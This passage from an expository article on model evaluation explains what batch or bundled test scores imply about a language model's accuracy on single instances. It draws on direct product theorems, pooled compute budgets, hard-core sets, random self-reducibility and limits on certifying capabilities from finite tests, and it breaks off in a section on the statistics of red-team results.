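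If u(x) is above 39% for some instance, the procedure fixes that instance in the first position. This leaves a solver for batches of nine with a success rate of at least 0.9⁹, and the same argument applies to the remaining positions. If the procedure fixes nine positions, the solver gets the last one right at least 90% of the time.

Canetti and colleagues thus arrive at the same 90% as the tenth root without assuming independence, apart from a small loss from estimating these chances from samples. Their bound allows the search for helpful companions more than 70,000 calls to guarantee a success rate of 81%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After the search, a new instance typically takes around three calls or fewer.

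The result depends on knowing the answers to the other puzzles in the batch. Canetti and colleagues also construct puzzles whose solutions even the puzzle's maker cannot check efficiently, and solving many of these can be no harder than solving one.

### Batches that are mostly right

People sometimes misread CAPTCHAs. If they get each one right 90% of the time, a website that required ten right answers out of ten would reject about 65% of its human visitors. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets (2008), in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, therefore studied tests that allow some mistakes. If every efficient solver fails on at least a share d of random instances, one would expect at least dk mistakes in a batch of k. They proved that the chance of making fewer than (1 − γ)dk mistakes is at most about

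(100/(γd)) · e^(−γ²dk/40)

For d = 0.2, γ = 0.5 and k = 10, the bound is 987, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 35% only when k reaches about 6,400. Jutla's *Almost Optimal Bounds for Direct Product Threshold Theorem* later improved it.

*General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (Holenstein and Schoenebeck, 2010) proves a bound that is useful for small batches. It covers every scoring rule under which an additional right answer can't turn a pass into a fail. Take the best success rate that any efficient solver achieves on one random instance. Apart from a small error term, no efficient solver can pass more often than one that solves each instance independently at that rate. At a rate of 90%, such a solver would get at least nine out of ten right in 74% of batches. So if a model gets nine or more right in clearly over 74% of random batches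 of ten, someone can use it to build a solver that is right on more than 90% of random instances.

The scoring rule can greatly affect what a batch score guarantees about single instances. If a model makes exactly one mistake in every batch of ten, its all-correct rate is zero, which guarantees nothing about single instances, but the model always passes a test that requires only nine right answers. Someone can hide equation 8 among nine equations with known answers and run the model until it gets one of the nine wrong. Its answer to equation 8 in that batch must then be right, because it makes only one mistake per batch. The method fails only if the model always makes its mistake on equation 8, and few equations can be like that, since two of them in the same batch could not both be wrong.

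The proof by Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets also uses mistakes on the companions to decide whether to accept an answer. In the conference version, the procedure always accepts the answer if the number of mistakes is at or below the threshold. Each further mistake multiplies the chance of acceptance by a number just below 1.

Other tests let the solver skip instances but allow no mistakes on the ones it answers. Ben-David and Blais prove a version of their theorem for such tests, showing that an algorithm that may choose which one of n instances to solve must still, in the worst case, read about as many bits as an algorithm given only one.

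### Scores that check only a total

The theorem by Holenstein and Schoenebeck doesn't cover tests that check only a total, such as the main tests by Chen and colleagues, because when two mistakes cancel out, correcting only one of them makes the total wrong.

Suppose a model classifies ten film reviews, five positive and five negative, and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. It gets all ten right 35% of the time, but it gets the number of positive reviews right 46% of the time, because a positive review marked negative can cancel out a negative review marked positive. If all ten reviews are positive, mistakes can't cancel, and the count is right only 35% of the time. The same accuracy on single reviews can therefore produce different scores depending on the mix of reviews.

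Cancellation is most common when the test checks only parity, meaning whether the number of positive reviews is odd or even. Any two mistakes then cancel. If the model gets each review wrong with independent probability η, Aggarwal and colleagues give a formula from which the chance of the right parity is

(1 + (1 − 2η)ᵏ)/2

For η = 10% and k = 10, this is 55%, barely better than a coin toss. Parity scores are also a poor basis for estimating accuracy on single reviews. If a model gets the parity right in 55 of 100 batches, the 95% range for its true parity score is roughly 45% to 65%, which is consistent with a per-review accuracy of 50% to 94%. For an all-correct rate of 35%, also from 100 batches, the range for per-review accuracy was only 87% to 92%.

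Yao's XOR lemma is the counterpart of the direct product theorem for parity. The XOR of several yes-or-no answers is 1 if an odd number of them are yes, and 0 otherwise. In the version that Akbari (2011), in *Hardness Amplification*, gives, every circuit up to a certain size is wrong on at least a share d of the instances. Smaller circuits then get the XOR of k random instances right with probability at most

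1/2 + (1 − 2d)ᵏ/2 + ε/2

where ε can be as small as one likes, although a smaller ε means that the result covers only smaller circuits. For d = 0.1 and k = 10, the limit is 55% plus ε/2, essentially the same as for independent mistakes.

The lemma works because the pool contains a hard core, a set of instances on which small circuits do hardly better than guessing. When d = 0.1, the hard core makes up at least 20% of the pool, so the probability that a batch of ten contains no hard-core instances is at most 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. At best, the circuit gets the parity of all these batches right. In the other 89.3% of batches, at least one answer is close to a coin toss, so the parity is too. The overall success rate is therefore at most about 10.7% plus half of 89.3%, or 55%.

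*On Yao's XOR-Lemma*, by Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson, surveys two proofs of the lemma and adds a third. The third proof starts from a direct product theorem, which shows that giving the full list of answers is hard, and then uses a result of Goldreich and Levin to show that giving the XOR of those answers is hard too.

A parity score clearly above 55% on batches of ten is therefore evidence that there is a way to solve more than 90% of single instances. But a score near 50% is very weak evidence that there isn't. If a model classifies each review correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would get the parity of 100 reviews right only about once more per ten billion batches than a coin toss would.

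### An ability of the model and the procedure together

None of these theorems shows that the batch solver can solve an instance on its own. The single-instance solver they construct combines the model with a procedure that chooses companion instances, calls the model repeatedly and selects an answer. This is enough for a complexity theorist, who assumes that no efficient algorithm solves single instances well, because the model and procedure together would contradict that assumption. But an evaluator usually wants to know what the model can do without the procedure.

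A model could answer only prompts with exactly ten equations and return nothing otherwise. If it gets 35% of random batches entirely right, the procedure works as well with it as with any other model, because every call contains ten equations. But the model fails whenever it gets equation 8 alone.

By contrast, most of the real models that Pan and colleagues tested did better on problems alone than in bundles, so 20 calls with only equation 8 would probably work better than 20 calls with random companions. That prediction rests on experiments with particular models and does not follow from the 35%.

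The procedure also needs much more compute than a single attempt. In 20 calls with ten equations each, the model writes 200 answers, and the user keeps one. The guarantee from the 35% therefore does not show that the model can solve an equation in one call with a fixed number of tokens, even for the 80% of equations it covers.

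## When success on a batch overstates ability on one instance

Bundling lowered most of the scores that Pan and colleagues measured, but a batch can be easier than the same instances solved separately. A solver may shift effort from easy instances to hard ones, or do some work once and use it for several instances.

### Ten instances with one budget

Suppose 90% of the instances in a pool take one step to solve, 10% take 50 steps, and a model can use at most ten steps on each instance. The model solves 90% of randomly drawn instances. If each instance in a batch of ten has its own ten-step budget, the model solves the whole batch 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), as in the running example.

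Now suppose the evaluator gives the model 100 steps for the whole batch. A batch without hard instances takes 10 steps, a batch with one takes 59, and a batch with two takes 108. The model therefore solves every batch that contains at most one hard instance, and the share of such batches is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 74%

The tenth root of 74% is 97%, which is seven points too high for the model's success rate on one instance with ten steps.

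The average instance takes 5.9 steps, so a pool of ten steps per instance is nearly always enough for a large batch. The table shows how the all-correct rate changes with batch size k.

| k | Shared steps | Hard instances the pool can cover | All correct, separate budgets | All correct, shared budget | k-th root of the shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 59% | 59% | 90% |
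| 6 | 60 | 1 | 53% | 89% | 98% |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 35% | 74% | 97% |
| 20 | 200 | 3 | 12% | 87% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 18 | 0.003% | 99.5% | 99.995% |

Per-item accuracy also overstates ability on a single instance. If the model does the easy instances first, it solves 96.5% of all instances in batches of ten, compared with 90% when it gets each instance alone.

If the 35% in the running example came from a shared budget of this kind, about 21% of the pool would have to be hard. The model would then solve about 79% of instances when given one at a time, and the root estimate of 90% would be 11 points too high.

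### Shaltiel's counterexample

Ronen Shaltiel used pooling to refute the strongest direct product claim one might hope for. The claim is that if no solver with budget T solves one random instance with probability above p, then no solver with budget kT solves k instances with probability above pᵏ. *Improved Direct Product Theorems for Randomized Query Complexity* (Drucker, 2012) explains the counterexample for solvers whose budget is the number of input bits they may read.

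Suppose T = 50 and each input is 52 random bits. If the first bit is 1, which happens 80% of the time, the answer is the second bit. If the first bit is 0, the answer is the parity of the other 51 bits, and a solver that doesn't read all of them can only guess. A solver with 50 reads therefore gets all the easy inputs and half of the hard ones right, or 90% in total.

A solver with 500 reads for ten inputs can read the first two bits of each, which takes 20 reads, and then use 50 more on every hard input. Nine hard inputs bring the total to 470, so the solver runs out only if all ten are hard, which happens about once in ten million batches. If the claim were true, the solver would get at most 35% of batches right, but it gets practically all of them right.

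Limiting how much a solver may read of each instance rules this out. Shaltiel proved that a "fair" solver, which may read at most T bits of any one input, gets all k right with probability at most pᵏ. The result does not assume that the solver handles each instance separately, since it may use what it has read of one input to decide where to read next in another.

Drucker's theorem allows pooling but requires a smaller pool. If every solver with T reads fails on at least a share ε of random instances, then a solver with αεTk reads for the whole batch, where α is at most 1, gets all k right with probability at most

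(2^(αε) × (1 − ε))ᵏ

For T = 50, ε = 0.1, k = 100 and α = 1, the pool is 500 reads, a tenth of the total for 100 separate budgets. Fewer than ten inputs can then receive more than 50 reads each. At best, the extra reads raise the chance of a correct answer on each of those inputs from 50% to 100%, and each such increase doubles the chance of getting the whole batch right. If no solver with 50 reads succeeds on more than 90% of single instances, a solver with 500 reads can therefore get at most 2¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 2.7%, of these batches entirely right. A score clearly above 2.7% would show that some solver with 50 reads does succeed on more than 90% of single instances.

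Drucker used Shaltiel's example to show that this trade-off is nearly the best possible for problems in general, at least when α is small. He also proved a version for the worst inputs, but its constants are far too small for a practical test. For example, it guarantees that success is at most 0.7ᵏ only when the batch uses less than a thousandth of k times the reads that one instance needs.

### Average budgets

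Pooling causes no overestimate if the claim about one instance also concerns an average budget. In the example with steps, a model that may average ten steps per instance can spend 50 on a hard one because it saves nine on each easy one. It needs only 5.9 steps on average, so it solves every instance. The 74% from the shared budget is misleading about a model that must stop after ten steps on each instance, but it doesn't exaggerate the ability of one that only has to average ten.

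Direct sum theorems, which concern how the resources needed to solve k instances grow with k, make this precise. In the basic version, one instance is again hidden at a random position among random companions. If the batch solver reads q bits on average, it reads an average of q/k bits from the hidden instance, and it is wrong about that instance no more often than about the batch as a whole. Reading the companions' bits doesn't count here because the person running the procedure made them up and already knows them, but a language model would still have to process them.

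That argument limits errors only weakly, since a solver that fails on 26% of batches may solve far more than 74% of single instances. In *A strong direct sum theorem for distributional query complexity*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2024) proved that a solver with error rate ε on batches of k instances yields a single-instance solver with an error rate of around ε/k. For a fixed ε, the single-instance solver makes around 1/k as many reads on average as the batch solver, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They started from the observation that Shaltiel's function itself satisfies such a theorem when reads are counted on average instead of capped.

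In our example, ε/k is 2.6%, close to the 3% error rate implied by the tenth root. But the guaranteed budget also grows as 1/ε², a factor of 15 here, and the theorem leaves other constants unspecified. The theorem supports the general rule that an average budget for the batch corresponds to an average budget for one instance, but it can't confirm the 97% success rate.

Ben-David and Blais show that something similar holds when resources are capped for the whole batch. When a batch of k instances is large enough, a solver needs a total of only about k times the average for one instance, because the harder and easier instances balance out. If a few instances need far more than the rest, that average can be much lower than the cap a solver would need for a single instance.

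### Token limits in model evaluations

An evaluator who allows 10,000 tokens for one problem and 100,000 for a batch of ten can accidentally create a pooled budget. The model can then spend 50,000 tokens on one difficult problem and 5,000 on each of the others. Its success on the difficult problem does not show that it could solve that problem within 10,000 tokens.

A limit that stays the same for every prompt doesn't have this effect. Pan and colleagues used a fixed limit for reasoning models, so the few gains they found from bundling can't have come from a higher limit.

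Tasks can pool resources even when each has its own prompt and run. If an evaluator limits the total time or money for a suite, every easy task that ends early leaves more for the hard ones. The score then depends on how the testing program allocates what is left over.

An evaluator who knows how many tokens went into each answer can easily correct for this by marking every answer that took more than 10,000 tokens as wrong, which gives the score under a separate cap. In the example with steps, this lowers the all-correct rate from 74% back to 35%. The correction is harder to apply when a developer hides the model's reasoning, or when the model goes back and forth between problems, because the evaluator then can't tell which tokens belong to which answer.

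### One matrix and many vectors

Shifting effort between instances helps only if some need less than others, but sharing work can reduce the computation a batch needs even if every instance is equally hard. Suppose the task is to multiply a fixed 1,024 × 1,024 matrix by a vector, and each instance is a different vector. The ordinary method takes 1,024², or 1,048,576, multiplications per vector, which is about 1.07 billion for a batch of 1,024 vectors.

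The 1,024 vectors can also form the columns of a second matrix, which turns the batch into a product of two matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices, each divided into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying this recursively ten times, until each block is a single number, takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications. That is about 276,000 per vector, or 26% of the usual number. The method adds entries from different vectors before multiplying, so it can't start until several vectors are available.

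However, Strassen's method needs more additions, so the full ten rounds save only about 8% of multiplications and additions combined. Stopping at 8 × 8 blocks and finishing with the ordinary method saves almost half.

If an evaluator allowed 300,000 multiplications per vector, the whole batch would succeed, but the ordinary method would get less than a third of the way through a single vector. Limiting the average across vectors instead of capping each one would not help, because every vector takes 1,048,576 multiplications when processed alone. The direct sum theorems for reading bits don't apply, since they count only reads, and reading one independent input reveals nothing about another.

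### Uhlig's theorem

Dietmar Uhlig proved in the 1970s that for some problems, a circuit needs almost no extra gates to solve many instances instead of one. Any function of n bits with a yes-or-no answer has a circuit with about 2ⁿ/n gates, and most such functions need about that many. Uhlig showed that a circuit of about the same size can compute the function on as many as 2^(o(n/log n)) inputs at once, where the exponent must grow more slowly than n/log n.

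The trick is easiest to see with two inputs. The first two bits of an input divide the function into four smaller functions, f₀ to f₃, each of which handles a quarter of the inputs. Instead of building these four, build five blocks, where ⊕ stands for XOR:

- g₀ = f₀
- g₁ = f₀ ⊕ f₁
- g₂ = f₁ ⊕ f₂
- g₃ = f₂ ⊕ f₃
- g₄ = f₃

Each quarter can now be computed from the blocks at either end of the list. For example, f₁ equals g₀ ⊕ g₁ and also g₂ ⊕ g₃ ⊕ g₄. If one input belongs to f₁ and the other to f₂, the circuit computes the first from g₀ and g₁ and the second from g₃ and g₄. No block has to handle both inputs, even if both belong to the same quarter. For the hardest functions, each block is roughly a quarter the size of a circuit for the whole function, so handling two inputs takes a circuit about 1.25 times as large as handling one. Cutting the function into more pieces brings this ratio closer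 to 1.

No general theorem for circuits can therefore establish that k instances take k times the work of one. Drucker notes that the known direct product theorems for circuits avoid the conflict by allowing the batch solver less work as k grows. Uhlig's saving is largest for functions with no pattern to exploit, whose circuits are little more than compressed tables of answers. His theorem doesn't show that a problem with a short solution method, such as 3(x − 2) = 24, takes less work per instance in a batch.

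### Comparing instances in language models

A language model that sees several instances together may also learn something from the others. For example, someone judging whether an online seller is a fraud may find a practice suspicious until they learn that honest sellers in the same trade do it too. *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that uses such comparisons.

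In Yang and colleagues' system, a model called the Actor answers each question separately and gives its reasons. A second model, the Reflector, reads a whole batch of questions and answers, compares them and picks out the questions that need another attempt. The Actor tries these again with the Reflector's criticism. The researchers compared this system with the Actor on its own and with ordinary reflection, in which the Reflector sees one question and answer at a time.

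Ordinary reflection is the important baseline because it also includes a second opinion and a chance to revise. The table separates the gain due to adding a Reflector from the gain due to showing it several instances. The figures are average percentage-point changes in accuracy over six datasets.

| Model | Adding reflection on one instance at a time | Changing to reflection on a batch |
|---|---|---|
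| GPT-4o | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +1.1 | +1.7 |

Reflection alone accounts for 1.7 points of GPT-4o's 4.3-point gain over the Actor, so comparing the batch method only with the Actor would overstate the effect of batching. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the averages hide that both kinds of reflection lowered scores on two datasets. For example, the model correctly classified 94.6% of text messages as spam or not spam without a Reflector, 90.0% with ordinary reflection and 91.9% with batched reflection.

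The largest gain from batches was in spotting fraudulent sellers, where GPT-4o's score rose from 69.3% with ordinary reflection to 74.0%. With 1,793 sellers, that gain is unlikely to be luck. Its 2.9-point gain on 448 graduate-level science questions could more easily be. Extra tokens can't explain the improvement on the three datasets for which Yang and colleagues give costs. Batches of eight cost 38% to 61% less than ordinary reflection, partly because the Actor had fewer answers to revise.

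The benefit did not extend to mathematics. On the mathematics section of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, GPT-4o scored 76.3% alone, 86.5% with ordinary reflection and 85.3% with batches. Compared with ordinary reflection, batching also slightly lowered science scores but raised humanities scores by 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparison helps when an answer has to be plausible and does little when it depends on an exact derivation. If so, evaluators have more reason to worry about shared information when they batch sellers than when they batch equations.

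Accuracy also depends on which questions are batched together. Grouping similar questions improved results on the more varied datasets, and Yang and colleagues warn that badly chosen groups can lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues batched news items or grade-school maths problems without a step for comparing answers, and found that accuracy stayed level or fell slightly at small batch sizes.

Other instances in a batch may also supply context that an instance lacks on its own. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) recommends batches as the default when language models correct grammar with as few changes as possible. The model receives a numbered list of sentences drawn from the input. If they come from the same text, the neighbouring sentences may show that an odd tense or name is intended, which can't be determined from one sentence alone. A good score in this format would therefore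 not be a good estimate of how well the model corrects isolated sentences.

### The gain in MTI Bench

*MULTI-TASK INFERENCE* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2024), an older paper, seems to show a much larger benefit from combining tasks. Its benchmark, MTI Bench, has 25 tasks with 200 instances each. Every instance has two or three sub-tasks and counts as solved only if all of them are right. In multi-step tasks, later sub-tasks depend on earlier ones, while in multi-part tasks, the sub-tasks share a theme but have no fixed order.

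The study compared three ways of prompting: giving the model each sub-task in a separate call, the same sub-task for several instances in one call (batch prompting), or all the sub-tasks of one instance in one call. GPT-4's scores were as follows.

| Task type | One sub-task per call | Batch prompting | All sub-tasks of an instance together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 25.8% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
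| Multi-part | 35.7% | 31.0% | 42.5% |
| Average | 30.8% | 32.2% | 42.9% |

Son and colleagues report a gain of up to 12.4 points for GPT-4. They seem to have subtracted the 30.8% score for multi-step and multi-part tasks combined from the 43.2% score for multi-step tasks alone. Comparing the same task types gives a gain of 17.4 points on multi-step tasks and 6.8 on multi-part tasks, an average of 12.1.

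Only the middle column involves batches of separate instances, where GPT-4 gained an average of 1.4 points in a single run. The other ten models did worse with batch prompting than with one sub-task per call. The large gain came from putting the parts of one problem together, so it is weak evidence that models do better on unrelated instances when they are batched.

Much of the gain from combining sub-tasks may not reflect better reasoning. Son and colleagues examined 107 instances that GPT-4 solved only when given the sub-tasks together. When given the sub-tasks separately, it had provided no answer in 25% of these instances and several answers in another 8%. Seeing the next sub-task may have made it clear that a single answer was required. The model used information from a later sub-task in only 6% of the instances and planned ahead in 3%. The remaining 58% showed no pattern.

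The researchers tested whether just seeing the next sub-task helps by adding either its instruction or its text to the prompt for the first one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the first sub-task of multi-step tasks rose from 44.6% to 46.3% with either addition. They describe the improvement as consistent across models, but accuracy fell in four of the 16 comparisons, and the test did not include GPT-4.

The strict answer format may also have contributed. Models had to put each answer inside a tag and match the key exactly. GPT-4 scored 0.39 with separate calls and 0.38 with combined ones on the final sub-task of translation and summarisation tasks, which were scored by how much the wording overlapped with a reference text. But when GPT-4 judged pairs of open-ended answers, it chose its own combined answers on 71.9% of the prompts. This suggests a real improvement, unless GPT-4 chose them only for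 their style.

### Controls for pooling and sharing

An evaluator who suspects that instances were easier in a batch than they would be alone can test one instance under several conditions. The table lists such conditions for equation 8, 3(x − 2) = 24, with a limit of B tokens per instance.

| Run | Companions in the prompt | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | B |
| B | None, but with the bundle's instructions and answer format | B |
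| C | Nine unrelated instances | B for each instance |
| D | Nine other equations | B for each instance |
| E | Nine other equations | 10B for the whole bundle |

The difference between runs A and B is the effect of the extra instructions. The difference between B and C is the effect of sharing a prompt with other instances, and the difference between C and D is the effect of those instances being related. Any further gain in run E comes from the pooled budget. To enforce the separate limits in runs C and D, the evaluator can have the model answer the instances in order and stop it after B tokens on each one.

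The unrelated instances should take about as much work as the equations. Nine film reviews that need one-word answers would be a poor match for nine equations that need working out, because the model would reach equation 8 in a different state. Even well-matched unrelated instances may interfere with the equation, so the gap between C and D measures the net effect of changing the companions. That gap may reflect less interference as well as more help.

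If D is better than C, the evaluator can move equation 8 to the front of the list, so that a model that writes its solutions in order has no earlier ones to copy from. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from the earlier solutions. If it remains, the other questions must have helped even before the model answered them. This test works less well with models that reason about the whole list before writing any answers.

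All five runs need many repetitions, and those with companions need new ones each time. Run A is enough to answer the narrower question of whether the model can solve equation 8 alone within B tokens, and no result from the other four runs can change that answer.

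## From typical instances to hard ones

Except for direct tests of one instance, every inference so far concerns instances drawn from the evaluator's test pool. An average score and the tenth root of an all-correct rate both estimate the chance of success on a random draw from that pool. The guarantee from hiding one instance in a batch does not cover an exceptional set of instances, which may include the one someone cares about.

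Suppose a model never solves a particular 1% of the equations in a pool and always solves the rest. It gets 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of random batches of ten entirely right. The tenth root of that score is 99%, which is the model's success rate on a random equation. But someone who knows the weakness can pick an equation from the 1% every time, and the model will always fail.

Complexity theorists distinguish average-case claims, about inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, from worst-case claims, about every input. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that a problem is hard on average only if every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeably large share of the inputs. A problem can be hard in the worst case even if the failures are too rare to encounter by chance.

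### Hard-core sets

The 1% in the example may be peculiar to one model, but difficulty can also lie in the task itself, as with the hard core behind Yao's XOR lemma. Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 hard-core set theorem shows when such a core exists for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. Suppose every circuit up to some size gets at least 10% of the reviews wrong. Impagliazzo proved that all circuits below a smaller size limit then do little better than guessing on the same sizeable set of reviews. This holds even if different circuits fail on different reviews, so that no single review is hard for all of them.

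Kumar (2025) points out in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* that such a set is easy to construct for a single circuit. If the circuit gets 100 of 1,000 reviews wrong, those 100 and another 100 that it gets right form a set on which it is right exactly half the time. The theorem is remarkable because the same set works for every small circuit at once.

In Kumar's statement, every circuit of size s errs on at least a share δ of the inputs. There is then a set H, whose share of the inputs is at least a constant times δ, on which no circuit of size up to about

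sγ²/log₂(1/δ)

is right more than 1/2 + γ of the time. For δ = 10% and γ = 1%, these circuits are about 33,000 times smaller than s, ignoring constants.

Impagliazzo's set contained a fraction δ of the inputs, and Thomas Holenstein raised this to 2δ ten years later. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) explains why 2δ is the best possible. For example, if δ is 10%, circuits that can only guess on 20% of the inputs get half of those wrong, which accounts for the overall error of 10%.

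The known proofs are by contradiction. Suppose there were no such set. Then on every large set of reviews, some small circuit would do slightly better than guessing. Boosting, a technique from machine learning, could combine these weak circuits by finding one, giving more weight to the reviews it gets wrong, finding another for the reweighted reviews, and so on. A vote among the circuits would be right on more than 90% of the reviews, which contradicts the theorem's assumption. The combined circuit is much larger than its parts, so the theorem covers only circuits well below size s. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem* (2024) proves that some loss in circuit size is unavoidable, whatever the method of proof.

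*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) shows that the theorem does not extend simply to questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose a circuit can always rule out one wrong answer in ten but has to guess among the other nine. It is wrong 89% of the time, yet there is no set of questions on which it has to guess among all ten. A task can therefore be very hard without having a hard core in the original sense. Gopalan and colleagues prove several substitutes for the theorem, each for a different measure of error.

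### One model's mistakes are not a hard core

The theorem requires that every circuit of a given size fail on at least 10% of the inputs. One model's 90% score on film reviews does not establish this, because another model of the same size may get all of those reviews right. Nobody can currently prove the condition for a realistic benchmark. The required margin is also large. With the values above, covering a model that performs a trillion operations per answer means assuming that the task is hard for circuits of about 33 quadrillion gates.

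If the condition did hold, any model small enough for the theorem to cover would be close to 50% accurate on a fifth of the reviews, however its developer had trained it. An average score of 90% would then hide chance-level answers on that fifth behind near-perfect answers on the rest. The theorem doesn't identify the hard fifth, though, and a list of tasks that no tested model has solved is not a substitute, because the next model may solve them.

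### Replacing one instance with random ones

For some tasks, success on average does carry over to every instance. Let p be a prime number and let f(x) be the remainder when ax is divided by p, for some fixed a. Someone who wants f(x) for a particular x can proceed as follows:

1. Pick a random number r from 0 to p − 1.
2. Ask the solver for f(x + r), where x + r is also reduced to its remainder.
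3. Ask the solver, in a separate call, for f(r).
4. Subtract the second answer from the first, again taking the remainder.

The result is f(x) if both answers are right, because a(x + r) − ar = ax. With p = 101, a = 37 and x = 5, the right answer is 84. If r is 60, the two questions are f(65) and f(60), with answers 82 and 99. Their difference is −17, which equals 84 modulo 101.

Whatever x is, each question taken separately is equally likely to be any of the p possible inputs. A solver that is right on 90% of inputs therefore gets each question wrong with probability 10%. The chance that it gets at least one wrong is at most the sum of these error rates, 20%, even though the two questions are related. So for every x, the procedure gives the right f(x) at least 80% of the time. Repeating it 15 times with new values of r and taking the majority answer raises the guarantee to 99.6% and takes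 30 calls.

Problems with this property are called random self-reducible. The procedure works even if the solver always fails on x, because the solver rarely has to answer x itself. Hiding equation 8 in random batches doesn't achieve this, because every batch still contains equation 8, and a model that can never solve it will fail each time.

However, the 90% has to be an average over all inputs from 0 to p − 1. If the evaluator tested only values of x up to 20, most of the random questions would fall outside the tested range, and the score would guarantee nothing about them. As with the batch procedure, the model on its own may still get f(5) wrong every time.

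### Which benchmark tasks have this structure

Exact arithmetic is the best candidate. Multiplying a fixed matrix by a vector works in the same way as the linear function. Multiplying two numbers modulo p takes four questions instead of two:

xy = (x + r)(y + s) − (x + r)s − r(y + s) + rs

Each of the four products is a random instance, so an average accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 60% accuracy on any original product, which is enough for a majority vote.

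A random self-reduction would turn equation 8 into random equations with the same distribution as the whole pool. School algebra allows this only in part. We can disguise equation 8, 3(x − 2) = 24, by shifting the unknown by a random amount. A shift of 5 gives 3(x − 7) = 24, whose solution is 15, and subtracting 5 gives the original solution of 10. But every disguised version still has a bracket multiplied by 3, so the disguise doesn't help if the model has difficulty with brackets.

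Proof writing and debugging have no known equivalent. For proof writing, it would have to turn a given theorem into several random theorems from the benchmark's distribution, whose proofs could be assembled into a proof of the original. For debugging, it would have to turn a given bug into random, unrelated faults in other programs, whose repairs could be combined to fix the original. Paraphrasing a problem or renaming its variables changes only how it is presented.

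There is also theoretical evidence against a general method for proofs. Deciding whether a formal statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Bogdanov and Trevisan report a result by Feigenbaum and Fortnow that, under standard assumptions, no NP-complete problem has a random self-reduction that fixes all its questions in advance. Their own earlier work extended this to reductions whose questions follow other distributions. A reduction might still exist if later questions could depend on earlier answers, or if it could inspect the solver's code.

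For some larger classes of problems, worst-case hardness does imply average-case hardness. In *Pseudorandomness and Average-case Complexity via Uniform Reductions*, Trevisan and Vadhan proved this for EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. If some of these problems are too hard for fast randomised algorithms in the worst case, then some are so hard that slightly faster algorithms do barely better than guessing on random inputs. The result concerns the class as a whole, and it doesn't provide a way to infer performance on hard instances from a score on a particular benchmark.

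### Why passing tests can't certify every instance

Without such structure, an evaluator who wants a guarantee for every instance can only run more tests. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, proved how little this achieves. They considered a model with n-bit inputs and an evaluator who can choose T inputs, adapt the choice to earlier results and see only the answers. The evaluator wants to estimate the number of inputs on which the model fails, to within M. If

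T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

no strategy can do this with a success rate of 2/3 for every model in the class, even if all the models are fairly small circuits.

Adding two 20-bit numbers, for instance, has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. With M = 1,000, the formula implies that even 137 million tests are not enough. The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2,001 consecutive inputs. A circuit can recognise such a block with only two comparisons, and the tests will probably miss it.

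Failures this rare, about two in a billion, hardly matter when additions are chosen at random, but they do matter if an adversary can search for them or if someone claims that the model has learned the rule for addition. Wu and colleagues proved the result for circuits and expect something similar for neural networks.

The result does not apply if the evaluator knows enough about the model. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model computes the parity of some subset of the input bits, but not which subset. Any wrong subset gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the error only about once in a million. But nobody can assume this about a language model. Random self-reducibility is more useful here because it relies on the structure of the task, which the evaluator knows, rather than the structure of the model.

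### Covering many environments at once

A less demanding aim is to know the model's average in each of several environments, such as different subjects, formats or groups of users. This protects against relying on a good overall average in an environment where the model does badly. Wu and colleagues proved that estimating m such averages to within ε can take on the order of

m/ε²

tests. In their construction, each environment is a single question on which the model's success rate is slightly above or slightly below 50%, and results on one question give no information about the others. Finding only the worst environment's average takes just as many. By this formula, measuring the success rate on each of 1,000 unrelated equations to within ten percentage points takes about 100,000 runs, ignoring constants.

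Environments that overlap need fewer tests. The evaluator can draw instances from one common distribution q and reweight the results for each environment. An instance that is twice as common in environment i as in q counts double in the estimate for i. The number of tests is then at most on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

where δ is the permitted chance of error. V, the χ²-radius, measures how well the best choice of q covers the worst-covered environment:

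V = min over q of max over i of Σ q(z) × (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)²

Here pᵢ(z) is the probability of instance z in environment i. 1 + V is 1 if all the environments are identical and m if no two share an instance. If there are 100 environments, each consisting of a different half of the same pool, and q is uniform over the pool, then V is at most 1, so the bound is 50 times lower than the corresponding bound for testing each environment separately.

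The evaluator has to know every environment and how common each instance is in it. Wu and colleagues also proved that the dependence on V is unavoidable only under a further condition on how the tests overlap with the environments. The result helps in planning a test across known subjects, but it does not protect against an environment that nobody listed.

### How much weight a test without failures carries

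Sample sizes for high reliability depend on how rare the failures are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company laboratory, asks how far one result should change someone's beliefs. Its subject is harmful output, but the calculation is the same for wrong answers. It compares two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a lower rate of rp. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

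[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

The table shows the effect for r = 1/2, so that the question is whether the failure rate is p or half of p.

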